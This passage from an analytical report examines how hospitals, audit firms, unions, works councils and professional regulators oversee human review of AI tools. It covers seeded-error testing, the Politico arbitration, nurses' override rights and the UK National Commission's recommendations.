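A reviewer can learn from feedback on missed errors but usually cannot change the software or the caseload, so the results should also go to someone who can. In American hospitals this is increasingly an AI committee.

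The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a clinician-led group that includes industry. Their September 2025 guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, recommends that each hospital set up a formal structure to oversee AI and keep the governing board informed. It also recommends that hospitals regularly test their AI tools, compare outputs with known values, look at outcomes and report adverse events. Tools that influence clinical decisions should be checked more often than administrative ones, according to the guidance.

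Nearly all of this monitoring concerns the software. The guidance warns that overreliance could diminish human judgement, but its remedy for staff is training, and it includes no measure of whether clinicians catch the AI's errors. It also does not expressly give the committee power to suspend a tool. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary, notes that the guidance leaves many details to hospitals.

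CHAI (2026) released detailed governance playbooks on 27 May. According to a commentary by the blogger p4sc4l, these call for named people to receive concerns, defined triggers for action and authority to suspend tools. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the Joint Commission launched a certification for hospitals the following week. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) explains that the certification assesses an organisation's governance and does not cover individual products or uses. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a particular hospital's radiologists notice when their software is wrong.

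The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) states the need for authority more bluntly: "Governance that can't say no isn't governance." But the certification planned in the 2025 guidance was to be voluntary, so a hospital can still run a committee that only gives advice.

Committees could start with incidents they should already be recording. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) gives a common definition of a patient safety event as any act or omission that harms or could harm a patient. Accepting a dangerous AI recommendation fits that definition, even if a nurse stops the treatment in time. If the hospital logs such cases only as software faults, the committee will not learn that the clinician's review also failed.

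### Audit firms' quality functions

Large audit firms have had longer to build equivalent systems, because they must manage audit quality across the whole firm. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK firms approve and monitor automated tools, some of which use AI. All six tested tools before releasing them, for instance by comparing a tool's output with the expected result.

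Monitoring after release was much weaker. Firms mostly counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. One firm reported usage against targets, which could encourage auditors to use a tool but would not show whether they questioned its results. The FRC encouraged firms to develop measures of the effect on quality, and the firms said they were working on this.

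The firms could withdraw a tool because they controlled which software staff could download and could remotely remove outdated versions from staff devices. But only some had written policies for retiring tools, and most repeated their approval tests only when a tool changed. One firm required a new approval at least every three years.

The firms supplied this evidence in 2024, so their practice may have improved. The FRC has since published its guidance on generative AI and agents, but a firm could follow good guidance and still not measure whether its auditors catch errors.

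| | Hospital AI committees under the 2025 guidance | Quality functions at the six audit firms in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the software | Yes, before and after release | Yes, mainly before release |
| Measure the human reviewer | Not required | No formal measure of the effect on audit quality |
| Can suspend a tool | Depends on the hospital; the 2026 playbooks reportedly call for this power | Yes in practice, though not all had a written policy |

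Either body could add three figures to its reports: the AI's error rate, the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch, and the share of sound outputs they spoil. It should also decide in advance which results will trigger action. Suppose a department normally catches 75% of seeded errors, and the committee investigates whenever the department catches 25 or fewer out of 40. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about one test in 20, which is probably tolerable.

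The right response depends on which figure is bad. If a software update has doubled the AI's error rate, the committee should consider suspending the tool. If the AI's error rate hasn't changed but reviewers have stopped catching its mistakes, a smaller caseload or a change in the order of work may help more. If reviewers spoil more outputs than they correct, more scrutiny of the same kind will make the results worse.

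### Surveillance, gaming and risks to clients

Staff may reasonably dislike a system that records their every mistake, particularly if a manager can use the record against them. The airport data partly support this complaint, since a score from 40 seeded errors is too uncertain to rank most people fairly. A firm could send individual results only to the reviewer and a trainer, and give the committee figures for whole teams. Screeners at the European airport knew that TIP was monitoring them, and professionals should also know that they are being monitored, even if they do not know which cases contain a planted error.

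Complete confidentiality would go too far, however. A radiologist who catches only five of 40 seeded errors has a true catch rate between 5% and 26%. Even a test this small can show that something is badly wrong, and patients need somebody to act on it.

Both reviewers and managers can game the results. Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, warn one another about them or object to everything. Managers may plant easy errors to make the department look good. The firm can reduce these problems by planting copies of mistakes its AI system has made, replacing them often and counting unnecessary objections. Someone outside the department should choose which errors to plant.

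The most serious objection to planting errors is that one might reach a client. An airport screener always gets a second look at the real bag, but a solicitor might send a letter containing a false deadline before learning that it was a test. The safest method is to mix closed or invented cases into the queue, so that no live decision depends on them. If a firm does plant errors in live work, the software should block the document from being sent until it has restored the correct version, and someone should confirm that it has.

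Even invented cases take time from real ones. If 2% of a radiologist's scans are tests, the radiologist spends 2% of their reading time on them. A hospital could exclude emergency scans and pause the tests when the department is short of staff. But reviewers are probably most likely to miss errors on those days, so the measured catch rate would be higher than the true one.

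## Unions and works councils

If a test shows that radiologists miss errors because they have 30 seconds per scan, they can rarely fix the problem themselves. Their employer sets the caseload, buys the AI system and decides what happens to anyone who overrules it. Professional duties, and much of the blame for AI errors, still fall on the individual practitioner.

In 2023 The Wall Street Journal described a cancer nurse in California, Melissa Beebe, whose computer warned that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe thought the warning was wrong. The system relied partly on the patient's high white-cell count, which his leukaemia could explain. But the hospital's rules required a blood test unless a doctor approved an override, and Beebe said she risked discipline if she overrode the warning and was wrong. Under those rules she had little reason to act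 on her own judgement, and she drew the blood.

A union can negotiate over workplace rules on AI that one nurse can't change alone. A collective agreement, which is a contract between an employer and a union, covers a whole group of staff. It can give them time to review AI output, a right to disagree with it, notice before a new system arrives and protection from retaliation.

These terms depend on one another. Suppose a contract lets nurses override AI alerts, but following an alert takes one minute and overriding it takes ten, because the nurse has to find a doctor and write down the reasons. Overriding five alerts in a shift then takes an extra 45 minutes. Unless the contract also limits the workload, most nurses will probably follow doubtful alerts. If managers rank nurses by how often they override, even a nurse with plenty of time has a reason to follow them. A contract could forbid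 managers to punish an override made in good faith and for recorded reasons, even if the AI turned out to be right.

### The screenwriters' contract

Hollywood screenwriters have no regulator, so their contract has to do some of the work that professional standards do elsewhere. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The resulting agreement with the studios, which WGA (2023) published in full, includes these rules:

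- A studio may not require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script, though it may require a generative tool that does something else, such as detect plagiarism.
- A studio that gives a writer AI-generated material to work from must disclose its origin.
- Such material does not reduce the writer's pay or credit.
- Writers may use generative AI only with the studio's consent and under its policies.
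- Each studio must meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss its use of AI.

A writer can therefore refuse to prompt a chatbot, but a studio may still hand over an AI-written screenplay and ask for a rewrite, which would be AI-first work. The agreement discourages this by making it expensive. In one of its worked examples, the AI draft saves the studio nothing on the first writer's minimum pay, because the studio must pay the minimum for a complete screenplay, plus the supplement for writing without assigned material, instead of the lower rewrite fee.

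The guild can take a studio to arbitration, where an independent arbitrator makes a binding decision. But someone has to discover the breach first, and a writer may not be able to tell that a studio has concealed the origin of a draft.

The guild's magazine, Written By, later reported that the guild had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that studios were generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to work on AI material. This is weak evidence that the contract deterred them, because the guild relied partly on what studios and writers told it. Studios also had another reason to hold back, since they may be unable to claim copyright in a script that AI wrote.

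The next contract changed little about how writers work. According to the summary from WGA (2026), it preserves the 2023 protections and runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The amendment, set out in full in the memorandum from WGA (2026), requires a studio to notify the guild if it sells an unaffiliated company a licence to train a commercial, public-facing AI system on writers' work. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, including any payment to writers. The duty to notify does not cover a studio that trains its own system. It concerns money and control over past scripts, and does not affect whether writers think independently when writing new ones.

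Film directors' 2026 agreement comes closer to protecting their judgement. The law firm Jackson Lewis, which represents employers, reports in *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* that the agreement reinforces directors' creative authority over AI-generated footage and sets up a training programme paid for by employers.

### The Politico arbitration

Politico, an American news organisation, agreed its first contract with its journalists' union in 2024. The contract requires 60 days' notice before Politico introduces AI that will materially affect journalists' duties (Washington-Baltimore News Guild, 2024). The union can then bargain over the effects, but Politico may go ahead if they reach no agreement. The contract also requires any AI that assists newsgathering to follow the company's ethical standards and "involve human oversight".

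Politico launched two AI products without giving notice. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. The other, Report-Builder, produced policy reports of about 500 words for subscribers that cited the journalists' work. The union alleged in NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide barred, and that the company removed errors without following its normal correction procedure.

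The union won the arbitration. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that the arbitrator found Politico had failed to provide notice, bargaining or human oversight for either product. Nobody had edited the summaries before they appeared prominently on the homepage, and the reports contained "glaring errors". Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief said they respected the decision, according to Press Gazette. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that, after months of further negotiation, the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive the summaries.

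With only the notice clause, Politico could have announced the products, bargained for 60 days and launched them over the union's objections. The oversight clause applied however long the two sides had bargained, so it gave the union a case against publishing unedited text. It does not specify how much oversight is enough, and an editor who approved each summary after a two-second glance might have satisfied it. A contract at the publisher Ziff Davis is slightly more specific, requiring people "with editing responsibilities" to direct and review AI-generated content, according to Nieman Lab.

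Enforcement was also slow. The union filed its first grievances, or formal complaints, in August 2024, and the arbitrator ruled about 15 months later, on 26 November 2025, long after the convention and the election. The contract forbids strikes during its term, so the journalists could not legally walk out while they waited.

The arbitrator concluded that AI, as Politico had used it, could not yet match human accuracy and reliability. The arbitrator was judging unedited output from products launched in 2024 and 2025, so the conclusion is weak evidence about the best systems in late 2026. The duty to oversee these systems doesn't depend on their accuracy, but Politico's contract expires on 31 January 2027, and the company could seek a weaker clause in the next one.

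### Nurses who disagree with an algorithm

In early 2026, nurses at several New York hospitals went on strike over pay, staffing, AI and other issues. Fortune (2026) reported that the tentative deal at NewYork-Presbyterian covered more than 4,000 nurses and included safeguards on AI for the first time. AJMC (2026) reported that contracts at the Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospitals also included AI safeguards.

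Under the union's contract, a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use clinical judgement instead, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a critic of the union's leadership. The site objects that the contract does not stop AI from eliminating nurses' jobs. That is a serious gap for the nurses, but the right to disagree is what protects their judgement about a patient.

Such a right addresses a problem that nurses report. In a survey described by Healthcare Brew, 29% of respondents said they could not override the AI with their own judgement, and 48% said automated reports often did not match their assessments, though a mismatch doesn't show which assessment was correct.

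American unions normally enforce a clause like this through a grievance and then arbitration. The New York clause is less than a year old, and its wording is open to dispute. If a nurse in Beebe's position relied on it, the hospital might reply that its sepsis protocol, rather than the AI, required the blood test. A stronger clause would cover any protocol that an AI alert sets off. It would also need to specify when a nurse must still call a doctor, because nurses cannot simply ignore a valid medical order.

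Other nurses have negotiated over which systems their hospitals use. Kane, the executive director of the New York union, says a contract at South Shore University Hospital lets nurses review AI before the hospital introduces it. The 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in North Carolina goes further by requiring the union's approval, according to the union's account in Healthcare Brew. A right to override helps only when a nurse notices the problem. Nurses who reviewed Beebe's alert in advance might have asked how it handled leukaemia, which could have helped every later patient with the disease.

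The timing of a review matters because a hospital that has already paid for a system will be reluctant to abandon it. MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) studied a 2025 agreement between the health group Kaiser Permanente and an alliance of unions, which aims to give workers a voice in all phases of AI use. Even there, the negotiators had different understandings of "inception", the point at which workers should become involved.

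An employer can also refuse all of this. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the university rejected a union's proposed AI clause. The memo would let Harvard use AI "in its sole discretion". The union could raise concerns at a committee but would have no AI clause to enforce.

### What German works councils can block

Works councils in Germany get their powers from legislation, so they don't have to win each right in a strike or negotiation. Employees elect the council, which is legally separate from any union. Since 2021 the Works Constitution Act has mentioned AI expressly. Suppose a private hospital company plans to buy a system that reads scans:

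1. The company must inform the council while it is still planning, provide the relevant documents and discuss the likely effects on staff. The council can object, but this right alone does not let it stop the purchase.
2. The council can bring in an outside expert to help it assess the system, at the company's expense. For most other subjects it would first have to show that it needed one. For AI the law presumes the need, though the two sides still have to agree on the expert and the fee.
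3. If the system can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, the company needs the council's agreement to introduce it. German courts apply this rule even if the employer does not intend to monitor anyone.
4. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. A company that goes ahead without agreement risks a court order to stop.

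The strongest right therefore depends on whether a system can monitor staff, not on the quality of its advice. A hospital might need agreement for an excellent system that logs each radiologist's overrides, but not for a poor one that keeps no record of individuals. Most workplace software keeps some record of its users, so the right covers a lot of AI.

A January 2024 ruling by the Hamburg labour court showed the limits of works council oversight. A company had allowed staff to use ChatGPT through a web browser with their own accounts, and the works council tried to stop it. The court refused, largely because the employer could not see what employees did in those accounts. The law did not require the court to consider whether employees were copying bad answers.

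A council can still use its power over monitoring to protect judgement. It could agree to the override log only if managers may not use it to rank or discipline individuals. It could also ask for a minimum reading time as part of the bargain, although a conciliation board ruling on monitoring could not normally impose one. The same power could hinder safety. Software that counts how many planted errors each radiologist catches is also monitoring, so a council could refuse to allow it.

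| Right | Does it reach professional judgement? |
|---|---|
| Screenwriters cannot be made to write with generative AI | Yes, though a studio may still supply an AI draft |
| Full pay and credit for work on an AI draft | Indirectly, by removing a reason to start with AI |
| Notice and bargaining at Politico | Only if the union uses the time to obtain safeguards |
| Human oversight at Politico | Yes, if the editor really reviews the text |
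| Nurses' right to use clinical judgement | Yes, if they have time and will not be punished |
| German information and expert rights | Indirectly, by helping staff find faults before the system arrives |
| German agreement on monitoring | Mainly working conditions, but it can protect people who override |

### Better jobs or better decisions

The best-known comparative evidence comes from the OECD report *The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023), for which Lane, Williams and Broecke surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in finance and manufacturing across seven countries. Workers whose employers consulted staff about new technology tended to report better effects from AI on their performance and working conditions.

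The survey measured job quality as workers see it. It did not measure the accuracy of anyone's decisions or cover hospitals or law firms. Employers who consult their staff may also manage them better in other ways, so consultation may not have caused the difference.

*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) presents case studies of how workers used their rights in call centres in Germany and Norway. Worker representatives there negotiated limits on how employers used algorithms to manage and monitor staff. This shows that consultation can change how a company uses a system, but the changes again concerned working conditions.

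The missing study would compare hospitals that use the same AI system, some with a right to override and protected review time and others without, and test staff in both groups with planted errors. Without such results, the argument that these clauses improve decisions rests on reasonable but indirect evidence about time pressure and effort.

### When a union's interests differ from the client's

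Unions exist to protect their members, and protecting a member's job may harm a client. Suppose a radiologists' union had won a clause requiring two human readers for every mammogram. In the Swedish screening trial, that method found fewer cancers than AI-supported screening and required much more reading, so the clause would have saved jobs but led to more missed cancers. A union with a veto over new systems, like the one reported at Mission Hospital, could also delay a system that saves lives.

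Defenders of the unions can reply that a professional's duty to clients sometimes requires disobedience. In Pluralistic's *AI is how bosses wage war on "professions"*, Cory Doctorow defines a professional as someone bound by a code that overrides an employer's demands. He imagines a psychotherapist who must watch 20 chatbot therapy sessions at once and step in if a chatbot encourages suicide. The therapist can't properly help 20 patients, but is there to take the blame if one of them dies. Refusing that assignment would protect the patients as well as the therapist.

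Codes of conduct give this reply some legal weight. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, for example, lawyers remain bound by their duties even when someone else directs them to act. But a duty to refuse doesn't replace the income of a junior lawyer who loses their job for refusing. A union can add practical protection, because most American union contracts allow dismissal only for just cause, and an arbitrator can reinstate someone who was dismissed unfairly.

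The duty to clients does not justify every refusal. When a union asks how accurate a system is on the hospital's own patients, the hospital can answer with evidence. A union that would still demand the same number of staff after excellent results is defending jobs. That can be a legitimate aim, but the union should not present it as patient safety.

It may help to negotiate job protection separately from the use of AI. Politico's contract barred layoffs caused by AI for its first 15 months, and provides retraining where practicable and ten extra weeks of severance pay for people who later lose their jobs to it. Staff with this protection have less reason to oppose a good system to keep their jobs, and may be more willing to report that a bad one needs replacing.

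### Practitioners without an employer

Many practitioners, including most barristers in England and many surveyors and accountants, are self-employed and have no employer to bargain with. A sole practitioner who values houses for a lender can choose whether to use AI. But if the lender pays a fee that covers only ten minutes per house, the fee affects judgement much as a manager's quota would, and no works council can negotiate it.

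Agreements also leave out some people who work beside the staff they protect. Politico's contract excludes temporary employees and lets the company buy work from freelancers. American labour law denies bargaining rights to supervisors, who can include senior nurses directing other nurses' work. In Germany, staff can elect a works council only if their workplace has at least five eligible employees, which excludes many small practices. Public and church hospitals there have separate systems of staff representation.

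Self-employed practitioners who agree on common terms may break competition law, since they are legally separate businesses. The European Commission relaxed its approach in 2022 for some people who work alone. Britain has an older exception in practice. The British Medical Association, a doctors' union and professional association, negotiates the national contract for general practices in England, although most of the GPs who run them are self-employed. If competition law allowed it, surveyors could negotiate a similar agreement with mortgage lenders to set a minimum time for checking an AI valuation.

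## Who sets the rules for a profession

If surveyors and mortgage lenders agreed on a minimum time for checking an AI valuation, borrowers would probably pay for the extra time without having a say in the rule. Many rules on AI raise the same problem. A requirement for human review may protect clients from errors, protect practitioners' incomes, or do both, and the people who write it often have a stake in the outcome.

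A profession can write its own rules, or an independent overseer can supervise those who write them. Members of the public can also study a question together and recommend what the rules should achieve. Healthcare in the UK now combines all three.

### Self-regulation and its critics

The main argument for self-regulation is expertise. Radiologists know which missed findings kill patients and which rarely matter, so they can require a check where it will do the most good. An official without that knowledge might require the same check on every scan.

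Professions also rely on loyalty to shared norms. In *Professionalism* (2001), the sociologist Eliot Freidson defended professions' control over their own work as an alternative to control by customers or managers, partly because members share a commitment to doing the work well. Practitioners work unobserved most of the time, which is when that commitment matters most. They may also take a rule more seriously if colleagues they respect wrote it.

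But loyalty can also mean protecting a colleague. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, the anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin raised concerns in 1990 about how many children were dying after heart surgery. The GMC did not strike off the senior surgeon and the hospital's chief executive, also a doctor, until 1998. A public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more babies had died between 1991 and 1995 than expected at a typical unit, and it criticised a "club culture" among senior staff. Parliament then created what is now the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) to oversee the health regulators.

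A self-regulating profession can also keep out competitors. In North Carolina, dentists held six of the eight seats on the state dental board, which sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by practitioners is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. The court noted that most of the complaints behind the letters were about rivals' low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers.

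### Research on occupational licensing

Economists have tried to measure how licensing affects what clients pay and the quality of service they get. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), by Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger, found that 29% of American workers needed a government licence and that licensing was associated with about 18% higher pay. Some of that difference may reflect abilities the survey did not measure. A White House review, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, but with better quality in only 2 of 12.

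These studies mostly compare stricter rules with looser ones, so they don't show what would happen if anyone could perform surgery. Quality is also harder to measure than price. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that early American laws requiring midwives to hold a licence reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. Basic requirements in a dangerous occupation may therefore do much more good than later additions.

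The closest parallel to human review of AI is the requirement in some American states that a doctor be involved when nurse practitioners, who have advanced training, prescribe drugs. Other states let them prescribe independently. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), by Kleiner and three colleagues, found that the stricter rules raised the price of a routine child health check by 3% to 16%. The rules were also associated with higher pay for doctors and lower pay for nurse practitioners. The study found no effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. This shows that requiring supervision can raise costs without a measurable benefit to patients, although these are crude measures of quality and an AI system may fail in ways a trained nurse would not.

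### Whether a rule protects clients or incomes

Suppose a profession requires practitioners to review every output of an AI system, and each review costs the client £20. The system is wrong 2% of the time. Reviewers correct 75% of its errors but introduce errors into 0.5% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, they correct 15 errors and introduce about five, so clients pay £20,000 to avoid about ten errors, or about £2,000 per error. The rule is worth having if each error would cost a client more than that.

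Now suppose the developer improves the system until it is wrong only 0.5% of the time, and the reviewers perform as before. They correct about four errors and create about five. Clients still pay £20,000, but get slightly worse results than they would without review. The rule now benefits only the people who collect the £20, although nobody has changed it or acted in bad faith.

Four questions would help an outsider tell when this has happened:

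- Did the authors of the rule cite measured errors, and evidence that reviewers catch them?
- Does the rule lapse, or need renewing, when those errors disappear?
- Can anyone who passes the same test do the review, or only members of the profession that wrote the rule?
- Did clients ask for the rule, or did competitors?

The dental board would have failed at least the first and last tests. A rule requiring two human readers for every mammogram might once have passed the first test, but after the Swedish trial the profession would need to show that local results differed from Sweden's to pass it now.

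A rule can lack evidence that it works without being selfish. RICS's working group cited no evidence that written decisions make surveyors more careful, but the standard adds paperwork that many RICS members disliked, which suggests that it wasn't meant to protect their incomes. It could still help large firms compete with small ones, which spend more time on the paperwork per job.

Automatic expiry is also risky. If a hospital stopped all human review as soon as errors became rare, it might have nobody able to recognise them when a software update brought them back. A safer rule would replace full review with spot checks when the error rate fell below an agreed level, and restore full review if the rate rose.

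### The overseer of British health regulators

An overseer can put such questions to a profession without needing its members' votes. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) audits the ten organisations that regulate health professionals in the UK and social workers in England, and reviews their decisions on whether practitioners are fit to practise. If it thinks a panel has been too lenient to protect the public, it can appeal to the courts. It also accredits registers for occupations that the law does not regulate.

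*How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, April 2026) describes an online workshop on practitioners' use of AI that the PSA held on 27 February 2026. The 38 attendees were 17 service users, 16 people from regulators, one from an accredited register and four others. Practitioners who use AI were absent because the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body, was consulting them separately. Their absence removed one source of self-interest, but it also meant the workshop lacked the people most likely to know whether a proposal would work on a busy ward.

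Attendees generally thought regulators should help practitioners apply existing standards to AI before inventing new ethical principles. One group compared AI-written case notes with dictated ones, since the person who signs either is already responsible for checking them. The comparison is fair as far as that duty goes, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many AI-written notes a doctor can properly check in an hour.

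Other findings concerned the conditions for using AI well:

- Guidance should vary with the risk of each technology.
- Training should continue throughout a career.
- Practitioners and service users should have clear ways to report problems.
- Regulators should state publicly that AI must meet suitable safety standards before anyone uses it in care.
- Frontline staff should not carry sole responsibility for risks that the wider system creates.

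Smith and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for the last of these. One attendee feared that guidance covering every kind of AI would become so general that "it stops saying anything". Several wanted compulsory training, while others worried that it would add to heavy workloads, and one asked for protected time for it during working hours. Some health and care workers have no statutory regulator and are not on an accredited register, so only their employers or a wider law could impose these rules on them.

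*How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals*, a two-page summary by the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), describes the findings as a starting point that needs further research. The PSA did not present them as policy.

On 17 September the PSA and 38 health and care regulators and registers issued a joint statement of intent. Bone (2026), in *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations*, reports that the signatories will develop "high-level principles" on practitioners' use of AI. Shared principles would help in a hospital where a doctor, a pharmacist and a radiographer use the same system but answer to different regulators. The statement itself places no obligations on practitioners, because it only commits the signatories to writing the principles.

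### The National Commission's report

The National Commission had a broader task, covering AI products and hospitals as well as practitioners. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set it up in September 2025 as an independent advisory body with no statutory powers. Two practising NHS doctors, Alastair Denniston and Henrietta Hughes, led it. Its official mission included supporting the government's ambition to make the NHS the world's most AI-enabled healthcare system. The Commission was independent of any single profession, but Digital Health's *Commission launched to help accelerate NHS use of AI* (2025) reported that it included experts from Google and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in the technology.

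The National Commission into the Regulation of AI published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The best known is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to L-plates for learner drivers. A new AI model would start work under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation only after performing safely with real patients. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the first users could be healthcare providers that had shown they were ready.

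As in Utah's prescription trial, a high agreement rate during the supervised stage could reflect careless checking. Planting errors or having cases re-reviewed blind would show whether reviewers were checking carefully.

The Commission also wants AI devices to be monitored continuously while they are in use, because their performance can change after a software update or a move to a hospital with different patients. HTN reports that the Commission is concerned that manufacturers themselves declare many AI products to be Class I, the lowest-risk category, so regulators know little about their risks and benefits. The Commission suggested that some of these products may need more oversight before use. Monitoring the device alone would not show how often clinicians catch its errors.

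The Commission proposed a model in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, practitioners and regulators have distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital would set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" of what happens after the system arrives. According to HTN (2026), one public body responding to the Commission's earlier call for evidence suggested that manufacturers answer for the design, providers for safe deployment and clinicians for clinical judgement.

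The split is clear in principle but less so in the earlier example of a radiologist with 30 seconds per scan. The hospital set the limit, so a missed tumour would be partly a failure of deployment, even though it would look like a failure of clinical judgement. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, welcomed the Commission's warning about clinicians becoming a "liability sink". But Medical Protection was disappointed that the Commission did not specifically recommend updating product liability law.

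The Commission concluded that practitioners must remain able to exercise independent judgement and challenge AI outputs, according to Fitness to Practise News' *AI healthcare regulation report highlights need for professional standards and clear accountability* (2026). The Commission also expects clinicians to become competent in the technologies they work with, with training and a clear route for raising concerns. The freedom to challenge AI, like the New York nurses' right to disagree with an AI recommendation, helps patients only if clinicians have the time and skill to exercise it.

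### Binding rules and promises

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance is a political commitment and does not make the recommendations law. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that, as one of the first steps, the MHRA will immediately begin a new phase of its AI Airlock, a programme for testing ways to regulate AI devices, focused on monitoring after deployment.

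| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulators' existing professional duties and medical device law | Binding |
| PSA workshop findings | Ideas for further research |
| Joint statement by the PSA and 38 bodies | A commitment to write shared principles |
| The Commission's 44 recommendations | Advice that the government has accepted |
| MHRA guidance on changes to AI devices | Draft promised by the end of December |
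| Qualification and classification of AI devices | Consultation due to begin in 2027 |
| Staged authorisation | The government is exploring it |

Even the binding rules do not cover every AI tool. According to MHRA guidance reported by HTN, some tools that only transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review are not medical devices under the current rules. The clinician's check remains one of the main safeguards for those tools.

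### How a citizens' jury works

Neither doctors nor the MHRA has special expertise in how much accuracy a patient should give up to have a human make the decision. A citizens' jury is one way to ask the public. Organisers select a small group that resembles the population, give its members time and evidence, and ask them to agree on recommendations. An opinion poll reaches more people, but most of them answer without having studied the subject.

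*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (2024), by Carter, Aquino and colleagues, reports on one such jury. The jury considered under which circumstances, "if any", Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease.

1. **Selection.** Organisers sent out random invitations, then chose 30 adults to reflect the population by gender, age, ancestry, education and where they lived.
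2. **Evidence.** Jurors received a handbook, online documents and recorded talks by four experts, whom they could question.
3. **Discussion.** They spent 15 days working online and three days together in Sydney.
4. **Recommendations.** They set out what they wanted, with reasons.

The jury's main request was for an independently governed charter and framework for AI in healthcare. Its other recommendations fell into nine groups. Those most relevant to human involvement concerned patients' rights and choices, and the governance and training of clinicians. The jury was a research project, so its recommendations had no legal force.

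*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes two British juries of 18 people each, held in 2019. The jurors considered whether to prefer an AI system that could explain its decisions or a more accurate one that could not. In healthcare, they favoured accuracy. The Information Commissioner's Office drew on the juries for its guidance on explaining AI decisions, published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance gives advice on complying with data protection law but creates no new legal duty.

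### What the public told the Commission

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare says it gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its online call for evidence drew over 770 responses, according to *Ask Me Anything*, its invitation to a public question session in May 2026. Other evidence came from polls, professional meetings and focus groups. The most thorough public discussion took place in workshops that spring in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Their 78 participants made up less than 1% of the 12,000, so the total is a poor guide to how many people had time to weigh the arguments.

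The Health Foundation, a charity, and the polling company Ipsos used the workshop discussions to draw up principles for regulating AI, so the workshops were not a citizens' jury. Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* that participants largely supported using AI if it was accurate and people oversaw it. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that participants ranked accuracy and oversight above faster adoption. They also wanted regulation to match the level of risk, and did not want AI to make care worse for any group.

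Accuracy and human oversight can conflict. In the earlier example of two people checking an AI that was right 95% of the time, their involvement added about six errors per 100 cases. A useful workshop would ask people directly whether they would accept those extra errors to have a human make the final decision. Some might accept them for a decision about ending treatment but not for a routine scan. Practitioners could supply the error rates, and a few years later the overseer could check whether the resulting rule still reflected those rates.

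The Commission says the workshops influenced it. According to the MHRA, the Commission's recommendations on continuous monitoring and on telling patients when AI is involved respond directly to what the public wanted. The government has accepted those recommendations, but the workshops have not yet led to a binding rule.

### Objections to public deliberation

A small group cannot include everyone whose care might suffer. If organisers chose 30 people purely at random, there would be a 40% chance that the group included nobody from a minority making up 3% of the population. With 78 people, the chance would fall to 9%. Matching the group to the population on age or education helps only with those characteristics.

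People who accept an invitation may also differ from those who ignore it. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021), by Flanigan and colleagues, notes that typically only 2% to 5% of those invited are willing to take part. Someone caring for a disabled parent might have strong views about AI in hospitals but be unable to spare three days. *Good regulation for AI in healthcare*, by the charity coalition National Voices, explains that the MHRA tried to fill some of these gaps by paying the coalition to consult unpaid carers, young people and people with learning disabilities. Groups consulted separately can give their views, but they miss the chance to change other participants' minds.

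Organisers also influence the result through the question, experts and examples they choose. The Australian jury could have answered that AI should never diagnose disease. But the Commission was advising on how to regulate AI in a health service where the government had already decided to use it widely. Participants could ask for strict conditions, but the aim was largely settled. Organisers would reduce this problem by letting people with opposing views approve the evidence in advance, or by letting jurors call their own witnesses.

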